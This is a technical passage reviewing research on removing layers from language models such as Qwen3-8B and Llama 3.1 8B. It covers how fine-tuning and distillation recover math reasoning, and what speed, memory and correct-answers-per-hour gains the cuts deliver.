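GSM8K solutions are short. Wang and colleagues, who measured how removing one or two layers damages test-time scaling, also tried to repair that damage in Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They used two sets of worked solutions:

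- s1K-1.1, with 1,000 questions and about 4.7 million tokens of reasoning;
- 10,000 examples drawn at random from OpenR1-Math-220k, whose solutions come from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

They ran LoRA on the smaller set and trained all the weights on each.

Accuracy stayed below the intact model's in all of these fine-tuning runs. Training all the weights worked better than LoRA, and 10,000 examples worked better than 1,000. Training all the weights on 10,000 examples helped Qwen3-8B most when two or three layers were missing, while the gains with one layer missing were small and inconsistent. As the model was given more thinking tokens, its accuracy gap to the intact model grew after training on 10,000 examples, and did not close and often grew after training on 1,000.

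The accuracy gap between the intact and repaired models would widen somewhat with more tokens even if scaling had recovered in proportion, so it does not prove, as Wang and colleagues claim, that fine-tuning fails to restore scaling. If more tokens raised an intact model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and a repaired model's from 20% to 40%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 20 even though both models had doubled their accuracy. Stronger evidence of lost scaling is a flat curve, where the repaired model's accuracy does not rise with more tokens.

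The LoRA runs had an advantage over the full fine-tuning runs, which used a single fixed learning rate. For each shortened model, Wang and colleagues tried five LoRA learning rates and kept the one that scored best on each benchmark. These are the best LoRA scores in percent. The number after each method's name is the number of layers removed.

| Model | Test | ShortGPT 1 | ShortGPT 2 | Reverse 1 | Reverse 2 | LaCo 1 | LaCo 2 |
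|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | MATH500 | 60.8 | 51.2 | 44.6 | 13.2 | 59.0 | 45.4 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 33.8 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 27.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| | AIME24 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 88.0 | | 92.6 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 71.8 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 44.4 | 37.4 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 40.4 |
| | AIME24 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The cell is empty because the paper prints the same values for both models in that row, evidently by mistake. GPQA questions have four options, so s1.1-7B scores close to chance on that test after every cut.

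Picking the best of five noisy scores makes recovery look better than it is. For Qwen3-8B with two layers removed in reverse order, the five learning rates gave AIME24 scores of 37%, 27%, 57%, 47% and 20%, and the table shows the 57%. This cut still stands out because it kept 93% on MATH500, and its 57% on AIME24 is not far below the 66.2% that Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured for the intact model in *ReCal* under a different protocol. s1.1-7B recovered almost nothing on AIME24 after any cut.

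The choice of training data may have held both models back. The 1,000 examples are the same ones used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into s1.1-7B, so s1.1-7B had already trained on them. Qwen3-8B was trained on other models' solutions, although Shrestha and colleagues found that shortened models recover more math accuracy when trained on answers from their own original model. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning can't change the weights broadly enough to restore long reasoning, but they leave open the possibility that large-scale retraining could.

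### Loops disappear, errors remain

Fine-tuning nearly eliminates looping, which makes the shortened models look better than they are. Wang and colleagues count an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence occurs in it at least ten times. By that count, 30% of the intact s1.1-7B's answers looped, compared with 63% to 100% for its six shortened versions. Full fine-tuning reduced the figure to zero in all six. In the shortened versions of Qwen3-8B, it reduced the figure to 3% or less, below the intact model's 10%.

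The self-checking habits of s1.1-7B came back as well. The table averages the published AIME24 counts per problem over the six shortened versions.

| Behaviour | Intact | Shortened | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 2.17 | 0.59 | 2.18 |
| Going back | 2.07 | 1.04 | 2.28 |
| Setting subgoals | 4.97 | 2.19 | 3.59 |

Fine-tuning did not restore these behaviours to the original level in most cases, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but the shortfalls for checking and going back were small, and only subgoals stayed clearly lower. Accuracy did not recover along with checking, which weakens the explanation that shortened models failed at long problems mainly because they had stopped checking their work.

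Self-BLEU, which measures how much the sentences in an answer resemble one another, ended between 0.73 and 0.79 in all 12 fine-tuned versions, compared with about 0.69 in both intact models. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as the models repeating their reasoning in more varied words. The style of the training solutions could also have caused it, and the published comparison does not include an intact model fine-tuned on the same data, which would distinguish the two explanations.

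On an AIME24 problem about p² dividing m⁴ + 1, fine-tuning stopped s1.1-7B with one layer removed from looping but did not lead it to the correct answer, 110. Before fine-tuning, the model found the right prime, 17, and then got stuck repeating one line. Afterward, it finished its solution but used the wrong prime, 11, and answered 5. It calculated the remainder of 625 divided by 11 as 10 instead of 9, and the remainder of 626 divided by 121 as 120 instead of 21. Its answer required the second remainder to be zero, so even the incorrect value of 120 ruled it out.

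Suppressing repetition without training works no better. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling settings of shortened Qwen3-8B models on AIME24, averaging over the three cutting methods. With one layer removed and 8,192 thinking tokens, a strong repetition penalty cut accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%. With two layers removed, accuracy fell from 14.4% to zero. A correct solution has to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty suppresses necessary algebra as well as loops.

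The evidence for fitted linear corrections, the other repair that needs no training, comes mainly from multiple-choice tests. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo et al., 2026) improved on earlier corrections of this kind, but its main experiments use nine multiple-choice tests and perplexity, even for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length.

### Better recovery in 2026

The strongest recent recovery on competition math comes from models that keep all their layers. Jiang and colleagues removed about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters by narrowing its feed-forward networks, then trained it in two stages. The first stage used fixed answers from the intact model, much as in SGR. The second was on-policy distillation, in which the pruned model writes its own answers and learns to match the intact model's next-token probabilities at every position. This gives it practice at continuing from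 its own mistakes, which the intact model's answers don't contain.

The method has a known weakness with repetitive text. If the shortened model has written the same line five times, the intact model may also assign a high probability to a sixth, so training to match its probabilities reinforces the repetition. Zhang and colleagues proposed ShortOPD in July 2026. It starts with short answers and gradually lengthens them, so training uses less computation on such text.

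ReCal's own contribution concerns the cut that comes before the training. It first makes a trial cut and runs the trial model and the intact model on the same text. The damage at each token is

damage = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, p is the intact model's probability and q the trial model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the intact model gives one of them 0.9. If the trial model gives it 0.8, the damage is 0.04. If the trial model gives it 0.1, the damage is 1.76, almost 50 times as much. In Qwen3-8B, the worst-hit fifth of tokens accounted for about 82% of all damage, and the same tokens still held 69% of what remained after both training stages. ReCal therefore gives these tokens more weight when it ranks the feed-forward units of the original model, and makes the final cut from that ranking.

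The table shows accuracy averaged over the AIME contests of 2024 to 2026. The intact model scores 61.4%.

| Method of choosing units | After the cut | After fixed answers | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Wanda) | 2.2% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| The same, reweighted by ReCal | 25.7% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

On-policy distillation raised math accuracy three to five points beyond what training on fixed answers had recovered. At the end of training, the model with the better cut was about seven points more accurate. However, instruction-following scores fell with ReCal in all eight combinations of model and pruning rule that the team compared. Jiang and colleagues name layer removal as a next step for the method.

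*Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (Lim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence against removing whole layers. It compares different ways of removing the same number of weights from the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, with no training afterward. Three methods that shorten the model by seven layers, including ShortGPT and LaCo, all left it at 0% on AIME 2025. Trimming the feed-forward parts of 14 layers and leaving attention alone kept 64.4%, compared with 72.2% for the intact model. In a smaller experiment, deleting entire feed-forward parts gave 0%, while thinning them by the same number of weights gave 62.2%. However, trimming lowered another reasoning model, Magistral-Small, from 56.7% to 30.0%, and it doesn't reduce effective depth because every layer still runs in sequence.

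*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) concludes from ReCal's figures and its own that improving the pruning matters more than improving the recovery. Those experiments trimmed within layers, but the greedy pruning of Qwen beat using ten times the training data on GSM8K, which suggests that the same holds when whole layers are removed.

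## Shortened models retrained on billions of tokens

Shortened models recover more of their math ability when trained on far more tokens than brief fine-tuning uses, but the amount depends on how many layers were removed and on what the training contains. Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned their shortened models on at most 328 million tokens. NVIDIA removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the result on 94 billion tokens, nearly 300 times as many. That model solved 71% of GSM8K problems after NVIDIA's full training, but only 24% when outside researchers briefly fine-tuned the version NVIDIA released.

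### Half of Llama 3.1 8B

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes two models of about 4.5 billion parameters each, both made from Llama 3.1 8B. The depth-cut model has 16 of the original 32 layers. The width-cut model has all 32, but its residual stream has 3,072 dimensions instead of 4,096, and each feed-forward block has 9,216 hidden units instead of 14,336.

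Two ways of choosing which 16 layers to delete were tested. Deleting scattered layers, chosen because their removal raised next-token loss least, left the model at 50% on WinoGrande, which is chance. Deleting layers 16 to 31 as one block, which leaves the first 15 layers and the last (counting from one), gave a higher loss but 59.5% on WinoGrande. The model with the block removed also did better once retraining began.

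The full procedure had four stages:

1. Fine-tune the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own text, because Meta's training data is private and a teacher gives poorer guidance on unfamiliar text.
2. Remove the layers, or narrow them.
3. Distill for 94 billion tokens, training the smaller model only to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
4. Train it to follow instructions, first on math and code, then on general requests, then on preferences between answers.

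Scores are in percent. The "kept" columns correct MMLU for guessing. The GSM8K prompts included five solved examples before instruction training and none after it.

| Stage | Test | Parent | Depth cut | Kept | Width cut | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 35% | 41.2 | 85% |
| | MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 84% | 60.5 | 88% |
| After instruction training | GSM8K | 83.8 | 71.1 | 85% | 79.8 | 95% |
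| | MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 82% | 59.9 | 79% |

The two small models have almost the same number of weights and were trained with the same teacher, text and number of tokens, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled. Before instruction training, their scores were close on MMLU and far apart on GSM8K. Having fewer weights therefore can't alone explain the depth-cut model's loss in math.

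Instruction training then raised the depth-cut model's GSM8K score by 54 points, compared with 35 for the parent. It is hard to know whether this recovered an old ability or taught a new one, because the instruction training began with math and code. The parent's score also seems to come from Meta's instruction-tuned model, which was trained differently. Either way, 16 layers are enough to solve many grade-school math problems. The depth-cut model still fails 29% of GSM8K problems, compared with 16% for the parent and 20% for the width-cut model.

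Coding ability recovered less well. On the coding test HumanEval, the depth-cut model scored 42.7% and the width-cut model 47.0%, against 72.6% for the parent. Removing layers is probably not the main reason, because the width-cut model kept all its layers.

The distillation recipe may also have been too simple for a model that lost so many layers. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which introduced the Minitron method, recommends matching the teacher's intermediate vectors as well as its output probabilities when a model loses a large share of its layers. Sreenivas and colleagues matched only the output probabilities. The earlier paper also advises narrowing layers rather than removing them for models of up to 15 billion parameters.

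### The re-test of the released checkpoint

NVIDIA released the depth-cut model after distillation, without instruction tuning. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it with their own recipe, QLoRA on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on the coding test MBPP+.

They report these as retention of 49.2% and 34.3%. The GSM8K figure implies a parent score of 48.6%, which is what Sreenivas and colleagues measured for the base Llama. The rest of Shrestha's experiments use the instruction-tuned Llama, which scores 79.3%. Retention relative to that model would be only 30%.

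The gap between 23.9% and 71.1% comes from instruction training, since both models have the same 16 layers and went through the same distillation. The lower-scoring model had a short run on general prompts, which raised its score by about seven points, while the other had a long course that began with math. Shrestha and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that strong results may need curated data and several stages of alignment on top of the 94 billion tokens.

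The loss is larger on their test of single-digit sums, where the parent gets 58% right and the shortened model 13%. The shortened model thus keeps only about 6% of its parent's lead over guessing. Shrestha and colleagues describe 13% as the score "after pruning" but do not specify whether they measured it before or after distillation. It probably belongs to the released checkpoint before their own fine-tuning, since NVIDIA published no earlier version. They add that fine-tuning did not restore the model's arithmetic.

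This test may be especially hard for a halved model, which has only 16 layers to do both operations. A written solution doesn't require doing both in one pass, so a model could be weak at one-pass arithmetic and still score 71% on GSM8K. Only NVIDIA can check this on the instruction-trained model, which isn't public.

Shrestha and colleagues treat the Minitron evidence as suggestive. Minitron differs from their controlled experiments in the share of layers removed, the way of choosing them, the training data and the later training, so its weak scores can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

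### Nemotron Nano 2

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the main counterexample to the pessimistic findings, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that NVIDIA made by shortening and narrowing a 12-billion-parameter one. The model uses Mamba-2 layers in place of most attention layers. Mamba-2 layers carry information along the text in a fixed-size running state instead of looking back at every earlier token.

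The parent has 62 layers, of which 28 are feed-forward, 28 are Mamba-2 and six are attention. Because each layer contains only one of these parts, the stack is comparable to about 31 ordinary decoder layers. NVIDIA removed layers one at a time, each time testing the deletion of each remaining layer in turn and removing the one whose deletion changed the model's output scores least. It took this method from *Nemotron-H* (2025), its report on an earlier model family.

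NVIDIA compared three depths, each after 6 billion tokens of distillation. Average accuracy on reasoning tests was 51.5% with 56 layers, 47.4% with 54 and 44.9% with 52. Despite having ample computing power, NVIDIA stopped at 56, cutting only a tenth of the layers, and got the rest of the reduction by narrowing them. The differences might have shrunk with more training, since 6 billion tokens is a small part of the final budget.

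For the base model, distillation used about 120 billion tokens after the depth cut and another 360 billion after the width cut. The table compares the two base models, and its last column gives the multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing.

| Test | 12B parent | 9B model | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.4% | 100% |
| MATH | 83.5% | 80.5% | 96% |
| MATH, hardest level | 67.6% | 63.6% | 94% |
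| AIME 2024, solved in 32 attempts | 56.7% | 30.0% | 53% |
| MMLU | 78.2% | 74.5% | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 84.0% | 79.9% | 93% |

Accuracy held up better on GSM8K than on MMLU, the reverse of the usual pattern, but performance on competition math dropped. With 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, the parent solved 17 at least once and the smaller model solved nine. Thirty problems are too few to measure the loss precisely, but a drop of eight is hard to dismiss.

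These are base models. NVIDIA distilled the reasoning version separately, with 70% of the text drawn from instruction and reasoning data, and then applied reinforcement learning. It describes the result as comparable to the 12B teacher on most benchmarks and at least level with Qwen3-8B. The 85.4% on AIME 2024 in the same report is the unpruned 12B model's score.

Nano 2 is good evidence that a model can lose a tenth of its layers and still reason at length. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that removing two of 36 layers from Qwen3-8B broke its long reasoning, and that training on 10,000 examples did not repair it. The Nano 2 result is less surprising for short problems, since Llama 3.1 8B kept over 90% of its GSM8K score after a cut of similar size and brief fine-tuning, except when the layers removed were simply the deepest ones. Nano 2 does not show whether a model can recover from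 losing a quarter or half of its layers.

### What a released model can settle

A third released model, Llama 3.2 1B, has 16 layers. Meta began with a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Meta then trained the pruned model on 9 trillion tokens to match the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, according to *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025).

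| Model | Layers | Also narrower? | Distillation tokens | GSM8K kept, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, depth cut | 32 to 16 | no | 94 billion | 35% |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 62 to 56 | yes | about 480 billion | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 to 16 | yes | 9 trillion | no comparable figure |

The models in this table differ in the size of the cut and the training data as well as the token budget, so the table does not show how recovery changes with tokens alone. NVIDIA reused the full training text of Nano 2's parent for distillation, but for Llama it had to substitute its own text. Nano 2's training text also includes synthetic problems that NVIDIA generated from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, which probably helps both parent and child on those two tests.

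Further training alone can greatly raise a base model's GSM8K score. McLeish and colleagues measured 4.9% for Llama 3.2 1B as released and 37.1% after training it on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, with its layers unchanged. A pruned and retrained model can even outscore the original. Sreenivas and colleagues narrowed Mistral NeMo from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and distilled it on 380 billion tokens. Its GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 58.5%, which they attributed to the training text.

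A released model sets a lower bound on what a shortened stack can do. Readers can't tell how much of any remaining gap is due to the missing layers unless the developers also publish a model that differs only in what was removed, as Sreenivas and colleagues did. Companies also rarely release the cuts that failed, so released models are a biased sample.

### Looping over the remaining layers

McLeish and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on small models. They took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 22 layers, and deleted layers 4 to 9, counting from zero. The remaining 16 form three groups: four at the start, eight in the middle and four at the end. The middle group runs repeatedly, and each pass receives its own previous output combined with the output of the first group. With r passes,

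effective depth = 4 + 8r + 4

so one pass gives 16 steps, two give 24 and four give 40. During training the number of passes varied at random, with a final average of four.

Training had two phases of 26 billion tokens each. The first used educational web pages to repair the damage from removing layers, and the second used an even mix of web pages, general instructions and math instructions. The full 22-layer TinyLlama went through the same two phases.

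| Version | Effective depth | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, trained the same way | 22 | 45.2% | 44.4% |
| Shortened, 1 pass | 16 | 26.5% | 36.2% |
| Shortened, 2 passes | 24 | 44.6% | 41.3% |
| Shortened, 4 passes | 40 | 51.7% | 44.3% |
| Shortened, 32 passes | 264 | 51.2% | 44.8% |

With two passes, the shortened model matches the intact one on GSM8K at nearly the same depth, with 27% fewer weights outside its vocabulary tables. It needs almost twice the depth to clearly beat the intact model. Looping therefore saves memory, but a model shortened for speed would have to run with one pass, where it scores 19 points lower on GSM8K. That score may be unfairly low because the model trained mostly with more passes.

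The second pass raises the GSM8K score by 18 points without adding any weights. So much of the shortened model's shortfall at one pass comes from too little computation, which running its remaining layers again can provide. McLeish and colleagues also tried keeping all 22 layers and looping the middle eight, but this improved math only minimally over the 16-layer version.

The healing phase improved the shortened model's multiple-choice scores but not its math scores. At 32 passes, the model scored 65.2% on ARC-Easy with healing and 52.7% without it, while its GSM8K score was 51% to 52% either way. For the intact model, the extra phase made little difference on either test. This differs from the brief fine-tuning results, where math usually recovered more slowly than multiple choice. However, TinyLlama solved only 1.6% of GSM8K before any of this training, so both versions learned the skill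 from the new data.

McLeish and colleagues also trained looped models on math web pages alone. With 32 passes, the looped OLMo 2 1B scored 51.6% on GSM8K, compared with 35.3% for its fixed-depth counterpart, and the looped Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.4%, compared with 37.1%. Each looped model had lost only two of its 16 layers. All three models have about a billion parameters, and the researchers say the method still needs testing on much larger ones.

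## Measured gains in speed and memory

People accept the losses in accuracy because they want a faster model. If every layer takes the same time and nothing else takes any, removing a share p of the layers gives

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Removing a quarter of the layers makes the model at most 1.33 times as fast, and removing half makes it at most twice as fast. Most published timings come close to these limits.

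Shrestha and colleagues timed token generation in shortened versions of two models, using Wikipedia text and a context of 512 tokens. They describe the cuts as about 10%, 18% and 25% of the layers. The layer counts below follow from the memory figures.

| Model | Layers removed | Ideal | Measured | Tokens per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 32 | | | 35.7 | 15.0 GB |
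| | 3 | 1.10x | 1.13x | 40.4 | 13.7 GB |
| | 6 | 1.23x | 1.23x | 43.8 | 12.5 GB |
| | 8 | 1.33x | 1.30x | 46.3 | 11.7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 28 | | | 38.5 | 14.2 GB |
| | 3 | 1.12x | 1.08x | 41.7 | 12.9 GB |
| | 5 | 1.22x | 1.16x | 44.7 | 12.0 GB |
| | 7 | 1.33x | 1.31x | 50.4 | 11.2 GB |

### Noise and fixed costs

The 1.13x for Llama is higher than the ideal, so some of these differences must be measurement error. The intact Llama needs 28.0 milliseconds per token, or at most 0.87 milliseconds on average for each of its 32 layers, but the first three deletions appear to save 1.07 milliseconds each and the next three only 0.64. In Qwen, a layer can take at most 0.93 milliseconds on average, but the last two deletions appear to save 1.26 each. All the layers in a model do the same amount of arithmetic, so real savings would be nearly equal.

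Timing errors of a few percent matter most when few layers are removed. Shrestha and colleagues report a speed-up of 1.1x to 1.15x from removing two layers, but removing two of Llama's 32 layers can't give more than 1.07x, and removing two of Qwen's 28 can't give more than 1.08x. They don't report the spread of their timings. Repeated runs can differ by much less than the gap between these figures. Yun and colleagues timed the intact Qwen3-14B on a 2,048-token input and got 676.7 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 2.5 milliseconds, or 0.4%.

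Real speed-ups also fall short of the ideal because some of the work happens outside the layers. The output matrix takes time, for example, and the computer's main processor has to prepare each step. If the layers account for a share s of the running time, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s·p)

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed many kinds of pruning on Llama 3.1 8B within one software framework. (This is not the Hu team that measured layer utilisation.) They timed prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, separately from decoding, in which it generates one token at a time. The brackets give the range of their measurements.

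| Layers removed | Ideal | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 1.29x (1.28–1.34) | 1.32x (1.31–1.34) |
| 50% | 2.00x | 1.88x (1.85–1.92) | 1.91x (1.89–1.94) |

Setting s to 0.95 gives speedups of 1.31x and 1.90x, which fit all four averages well. So about 5% of the intact model's time goes to work that deleting layers can't remove, and that work takes nearly 10% of the time once half the layers are gone.

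Other set-ups fall further short of the ideal speedup. *SimDiff* (2026) reports speedups for Llama 3.1 8B of 1.17x with six layers removed and 1.49x with 12 removed, against ideals of 1.23x and 1.60x. The intact model ran at 97.4 tokens per second in that test and at 35.7 in Shrestha's, so only the ratios within a study are comparable.

### Deleting layers or thinning them

Deleting layers gives more speed than most other ways of removing the same share of a model. With half the weights removed, Hu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.77x for prefill and 1.70x for decoding when they narrowed the layers, but only 1.08x and 1.14x when they zeroed individual weights in a regular pattern. Skipping a quarter of the layer computations, chosen separately for each token, slowed decoding to 0.91x the intact model's speed because the software had to keep working out which tokens to skip.

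*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) gives one reason why deleting layers saves more time than narrowing them. The computer must launch several small GPU programs for every layer, and a narrower layer needs as many launches as a full one. The difference is modest. At 30% compression, the vision-language model LLaVA took 80.7 milliseconds with layers deleted and 84.4 milliseconds with layers narrowed.

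Whether deletion or narrowing loses less accuracy can depend on how much of the model is removed. In tests by Hu and colleagues, removing a quarter of the model left an average accuracy gap to the intact model of 10.6% for deletion and 12.6% for narrowing. Removing half left a gap of 30.3% for deletion and 26.1% for narrowing.

### Memory

In Shrestha's tests, removing a quarter of the layers cut GPU memory use by 22% for Llama and 21% for Qwen. The reduction was less than a quarter because the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back stay the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, these tables hold about 1.05 billion of the 8.03 billion weights.

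The figures match the size of the weights alone, at two bytes each, and leave out the KV cache. The model stores two vectors per layer in this cache for every token in the context, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text at each step. In Llama 3.1 8B the cache takes 4 KB per layer per token, or 4 GB for a context of 32,768 tokens. Removing eight layers saves 1 GB per conversation of that length. A server with ten such conversations open would save 10 GB of cache and 3.3 GB of weights.

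The number format affects memory more than any of these cuts. Lu and colleagues list 23.4 GB for a Llama with eight layers removed, twice what Shrestha and colleagues measured for a model of the same shape. The larger figure is what 6.29 billion weights take at four bytes each. Shrestha and colleagues add that storing weights in fewer bits often does little for speed in realistic settings, so an engineer may want to remove layers as well. Lu and colleagues' shortened model took 210 seconds on a standard text set, but they give no time for the intact model, so the speed-up can't be calculated.

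### Why paired layers need two GPUs

Layer Parallelism does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, so if one layer already keeps a single GPU fully busy, running two layers side by side takes as long as running them in sequence.

González and colleagues therefore spread each pair of layers over two GPUs with a variant of tensor parallelism. In ordinary tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer's matrices, so two GPUs would each compute half of layer f, exchange results, compute half of layer g, and exchange again. With pairing, one GPU computes f while the other computes g, and they exchange results once.

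Suppose a layer takes 1.0 milliseconds of arithmetic on one GPU and an exchange takes 0.4. Two layers then take:

| Arrangement | Time for two layers |
|---|---|
| One GPU, in sequence | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 ms |
| One GPU, paired | 2.0 ms |
| Two GPUs, ordinary tensor parallelism | 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 1.8 ms |
| Two GPUs, paired | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 ms |

Both two-GPU arrangements give each GPU the same amount of arithmetic. Pairing gives a 1.29x speedup here because it saves an exchange of data between GPUs, and in a real system it also saves other fixed overhead in each step. *Ladder-Residual* addresses the same bottleneck by letting GPUs compute while they exchange data, and reports 29% faster inference for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight devices. Converting only part of Llama 3.1 8B to the Ladder-Residual design took 3 billion tokens of retraining, whereas pairing needs none.

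In the first version of their paper, González and colleagues compared paired models with intact models that already used ordinary tensor parallelism. The timings are for generating one token after the longest prompt they tried.

| Model | Effective depth | Ideal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25 of 32 | 1.28x | 1.29x |
| | 23 | 1.39x | 1.38x |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 of 28 | 1.22x | 1.22x |
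| | 20 | 1.40x | 1.35x |

MMLU accuracy falls steeply in the second row for each model. Unlike the invented example, the measured timings reach the ideal, so exchanges and other fixed overhead must have taken up nearly all the time in this test. That is plausible for a single token, which needs little arithmetic. The speedup should be smaller for longer prompts and larger batches.

The final version of the paper gives a lower headline figure for Llama 2 7B, 1.19x the throughput for an average accuracy loss of 1.5%. In the earlier accuracy results, a loss of that size corresponds to an effective depth of 25 or 26, where the ideal speedup is 1.28x or 1.23x. The 1.19x figure is probably the better guide to everyday use.

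Pairing saves no memory for weights, and it uses a second GPU. If the model fits on one GPU, the owner could put a complete copy on each and serve twice as many users with no loss of accuracy. Pairing makes more sense when a single user's waiting time matters, or when the model is too large for one GPU.

### Running a smaller model instead

In the accuracy results of González and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, with layers paired to reduce its effective depth to 25, averages 63.9% on seven multiple-choice tests. The intact Llama 3.2 3B averages 65.1%, and it scores 56.1% on MMLU against 45.3% for the paired model. Llama 3.2 3B has less than half as many weights and fits on one GPU. It is also more than a year newer, so its higher scores mostly reflect better training, but someone choosing a model today can use it.

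Lu and colleagues argued the opposite about their shortened Llama 3.1 8B. They removed its last eight layers, then trained the output matrix and the last three remaining layers on Dolly, a public instruction dataset (not the Dolci set that Shrestha and colleagues used). The table compares the shortened model with models of similar size on the eight multiple-choice tests Lu and colleagues used.

| Model | Weights | Average | MMLU |
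|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, intact | 8.03 billion | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shortened | 6.29 billion | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.03 billion | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.72 billion | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 7.51 billion | 56.0% | 50.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.74 billion | 54.8% | 48.6% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 6.24 billion | 30.3% | 24.3% |

The shortened model does very well on MMLU and ties with Qwen1.5-7B on average, with 19% fewer weights. Its win over ChatGLM2-6B means little, because random guessing would average 31% on these tests, so the scoring method probably didn't suit that model. Lu and colleagues stress that their model needed up to a million times fewer training tokens than models trained from scratch, but they count only the 15 million tokens used for fine-tuning, not the more than 15 trillion used to train the original Llama.

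The competing models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, and every test is multiple choice. A Llama model shortened the same way, by removing its eight deepest layers, kept only 63% of its GSM8K score after Shrestha's general fine-tuning, so a smaller intact model could well be better for math.

### Correct answers per hour

A faster model that makes more mistakes can still produce more correct answers in the same time. The number of correct answers per hour changes by a factor of

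speed-up × retention

so a cut pays off on this measure only if retention is above 1 / speed-up. A speed-up of 1.30x needs a retention of at least 77%.

The next table applies this to Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, assuming that every solution is 200 tokens long and that the model solves one problem at a time. The token speeds are Shrestha's, and the scores are the best after fine-tuning at each depth.

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Solutions per hour | Correct | Wrong |
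|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 643 | 510 | 133 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 727 | 545 | 182 |
| 6 | 64.9% | 788 | 511 | 277 |
| 8 | 60.1% | 833 | 501 | 332 |

With eight layers removed, the model writes 30% more solutions in the same time, but slightly fewer correct ones and two and a half times as many wrong ones. Each user would wait 4.3 seconds for a solution instead of 5.6. Removing three layers yields 7% more correct solutions, but part of that gain comes from a measured speedup of 1.13x, which is suspicious because it exceeds the ideal 1.10x. At the ideal speedup, the gain would be about 4%.

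Qwen2.5-7B does worse. Even with the best choice of layers to remove, it gives 3% fewer correct answers per hour with three removed, 5% fewer with five and 23% fewer with seven.

Sorting or multiple-choice work gives the opposite result. Llama with eight layers removed kept 98% of its raw MMLU score after fine-tuning on its own answers. This kind of scoring mostly involves reading a prompt, and Hu and colleagues measured a 1.29x speedup for prompt reading with a quarter of the layers removed. At that speed, the shortened model would give about 27% more correct answers per hour. It would also give about 33% more wrong ones, because it answers faster and has a slightly higher error rate.
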